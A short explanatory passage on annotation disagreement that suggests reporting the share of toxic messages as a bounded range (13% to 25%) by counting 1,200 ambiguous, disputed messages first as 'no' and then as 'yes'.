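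Some messages will have no single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, counting all ambiguous texts as "no" for the lower end and "yes" for the upper end. If all 1,200 messages on which A and B disagree were ambiguous, the share of toxic messages would lie between 13% and 25%. This range assumes that all the other messages are labeled correctly, which the team can only find out by checking some of them.
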